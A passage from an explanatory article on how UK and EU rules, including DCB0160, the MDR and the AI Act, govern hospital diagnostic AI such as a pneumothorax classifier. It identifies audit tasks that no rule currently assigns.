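The British rule closest to a local audit is NHS England's standard DCB0160, which requires an organisation that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the hazards and keep a log of them. The officer could, for example, assess what happens if the classifier misses a pneumothorax. But the standard is about managing risk, so a hospital can meet it without measuring the classifier's sensitivity on its own patients.

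The MHRA's national commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, on subjects including change control plans, staged authorisation, monitoring and shared responsibility. The government accepted them in October, but this is a political commitment that creates no new legal duties for hospitals or manufacturers until legislation or binding standards follow.

Staged authorisation allows a product limited use at first and wider use as evidence accumulates. It addresses the same problem as the FDA's proposal to accept monitoring in place of premarket proof, but exposes fewer patients while the uncertainty is greatest. The first hospitals to use the product should differ from one another, as in the staged release of an update.

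Shared responsibility is sensible in principle, since the manufacturer has the model and the hospital has the diagnoses, but each could assume that the other is checking. A rule that divides responsibility has to specify who confirms missed cases, who pays for it, and who may switch the system off.

The MHRA has been testing some of these ideas since 2024 in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works out with companies how to produce evidence for products that don't fit the rules well. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The first group included FAMOS, the monitoring platform that Luis and colleagues tested at two NHS trusts. The problems the team ran into, such as the loss of raw data, would have been more disruptive if discovered after a national rule required such monitoring.

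RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a conference in Boston, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### The EU's device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, the European counterpart of an approved body, must assess anything in class IIa or above. So a program that could be in the lowest class in Britain needs an outside assessment in the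 EU.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes. For the highest-risk devices, the body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has no equivalent of an American change control plan, though the European Commission proposed one in December 2025.

Devices certified under the EU's previous directives may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as their manufacturers make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group lists a change of algorithm as an example of a significant change. A manufacturer that wants to retrain an older classifier may therefore have to obtain a full new certificate first, and the expense gives it a reason to leave the model alone even when the patients it is used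 on have changed.

Manufacturers must run a surveillance system throughout a device's life and report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious. The last requirement comes closer than the American rules to catching gradual decline, but it covers only reported incidents, so it leaves out a missed pneumothorax that nobody has traced to the software.

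### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The pneumothorax classifier qualifies. The Act was due to apply to such products from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. The Act applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses it lists separately as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage. A hospital should therefore check which category covers software that sorts patients in its emergency department.

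Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Manufacturers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The woman who asked in October about her X-ray from February would have been two months too late if her hospital had kept its logs only for the minimum. Six months would hardly suit a diagnosis that a patient may question years later. Article 12 also doesn't list the entries a diagnostic log needs, such as the threshold, the prompt or what the radiologist saw.

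Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are sensible, but a hospital can fulfil them on paper without finding out whether its overseers catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model shows that having a qualified person present does little to guarantee that errors are caught.

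Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system themselves. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, watch how the system operates, and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. None of the American or British device rules requires this much of hospitals. The duty's effect will depend on the manufacturer's instructions, because a hospital told only to report obvious malfunctions can comply without checking whether any diagnosis was correct.

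Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification" and need no new assessment, even if the system keeps learning in use. The duties under the device regulation still apply, so an update that is exempt under the Act could still need a notified body's attention under the regulation. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 also requires manufacturers to address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't prescribe how.

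Hospitals may never have to follow much of the AI Act, because the Commission's proposal to revise the device regulation would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's first annex. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products listed there, so lawmakers would have to write the requirements for logging and oversight into device law instead. The change would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. But it would also remove the only general EU rule that makes hospitals monitor diagnostic AI, unless device law took over the duties in Article 26 as well.

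### Too much burden, or too much trust

Companies argue that these rules delay useful products when the requirements are heavy or unclear. The Chamber of Commerce warns that investment will be lost and American companies will fall behind foreign competitors. It has an interest in saying so, but the simulations by Feng and colleagues showed that delay can harm patients too.

The opposite complaint is that regulators trust manufacturers too much. A manufacturer makes the initial decision on whether its product is a device and whether a change is significant. It also writes the test protocol, chooses the test data, runs the tests and collects the complaints. The FDA or a notified body reviews much of this work, but mostly by reading documents. Notified bodies audit manufacturers every year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but they examine the company's procedures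 and records, not the software's accuracy in a particular hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of relying on a developer's figures.

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different stages. Companies mostly object to filings and delays before release, while the worst gaps come afterwards. More paperwork before sale would probably not have revealed the fault that monitoring found in BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern. A regulator could therefore ask for fewer filings about small, planned changes and in return require manufacturers to obtain confirmed diagnoses from the hospitals that use their products.

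Under such a rule, hospital staff would still have to spend time rereading scans and tracing patients, and hospitals would reasonably expect manufacturers to pay for some of that time. Small companies might struggle to pay, so a flat requirement would favour large ones. The amount of monitoring should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do and how many patients' scans the software reads.

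### Audit tasks that the rules leave to nobody

A manufacturer and a hospital could follow every rule described here and still leave important work undone. The table lists some of the earlier audit tasks next to the closest legal duty for each.

| Task | Nearest duty | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding disease in patients whom the software cleared | Manufacturers investigate complaints and incidents | Recheck a sample of cleared patients |
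| Testing an update on a hospital's own patients | Manufacturers test before release; NHS organisations in England assess hazards | Measure the new version's accuracy at each site |
| Rerunning an old diagnosis | EU manufacturers keep technical documents for at least ten years | Keep a working copy with its database, prompt and threshold |
| Checking whether clinicians catch errors | EU hospitals appoint competent overseers from August 2028 | Compare readings before and after clinicians see the output |
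| Studying how several systems affect one another | EU manufacturers analyse this "where relevant" from August 2028 | Give them a list of the other systems in each hospital |
| Pooling confirmed cases | Each manufacturer collects its own reports | Share diagnoses between hospitals |

Most of these tasks need information from both the manufacturer and the hospital. That may be why no rule assigns the tasks, since neither could easily do them alone. A regulator could solve this problem for missed cases by requiring the manufacturer to pay for a random check of cleared patients and the hospital to carry it out.

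Until a regulator assigns these tasks, a hospital can do so in its purchase contract. It might require the manufacturer to preserve each version for ten years, give 30 days' notice of any change, including changes a supplier makes to an underlying model, and provide the old version for comparison. In return, the hospital could promise to supply a fixed number of confirmed diagnoses each month. Large hospital groups have the bargaining power to insist on such terms, but small hospitals usually don't. Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect a fault by themselves, so they most need a regulator to set these rules.
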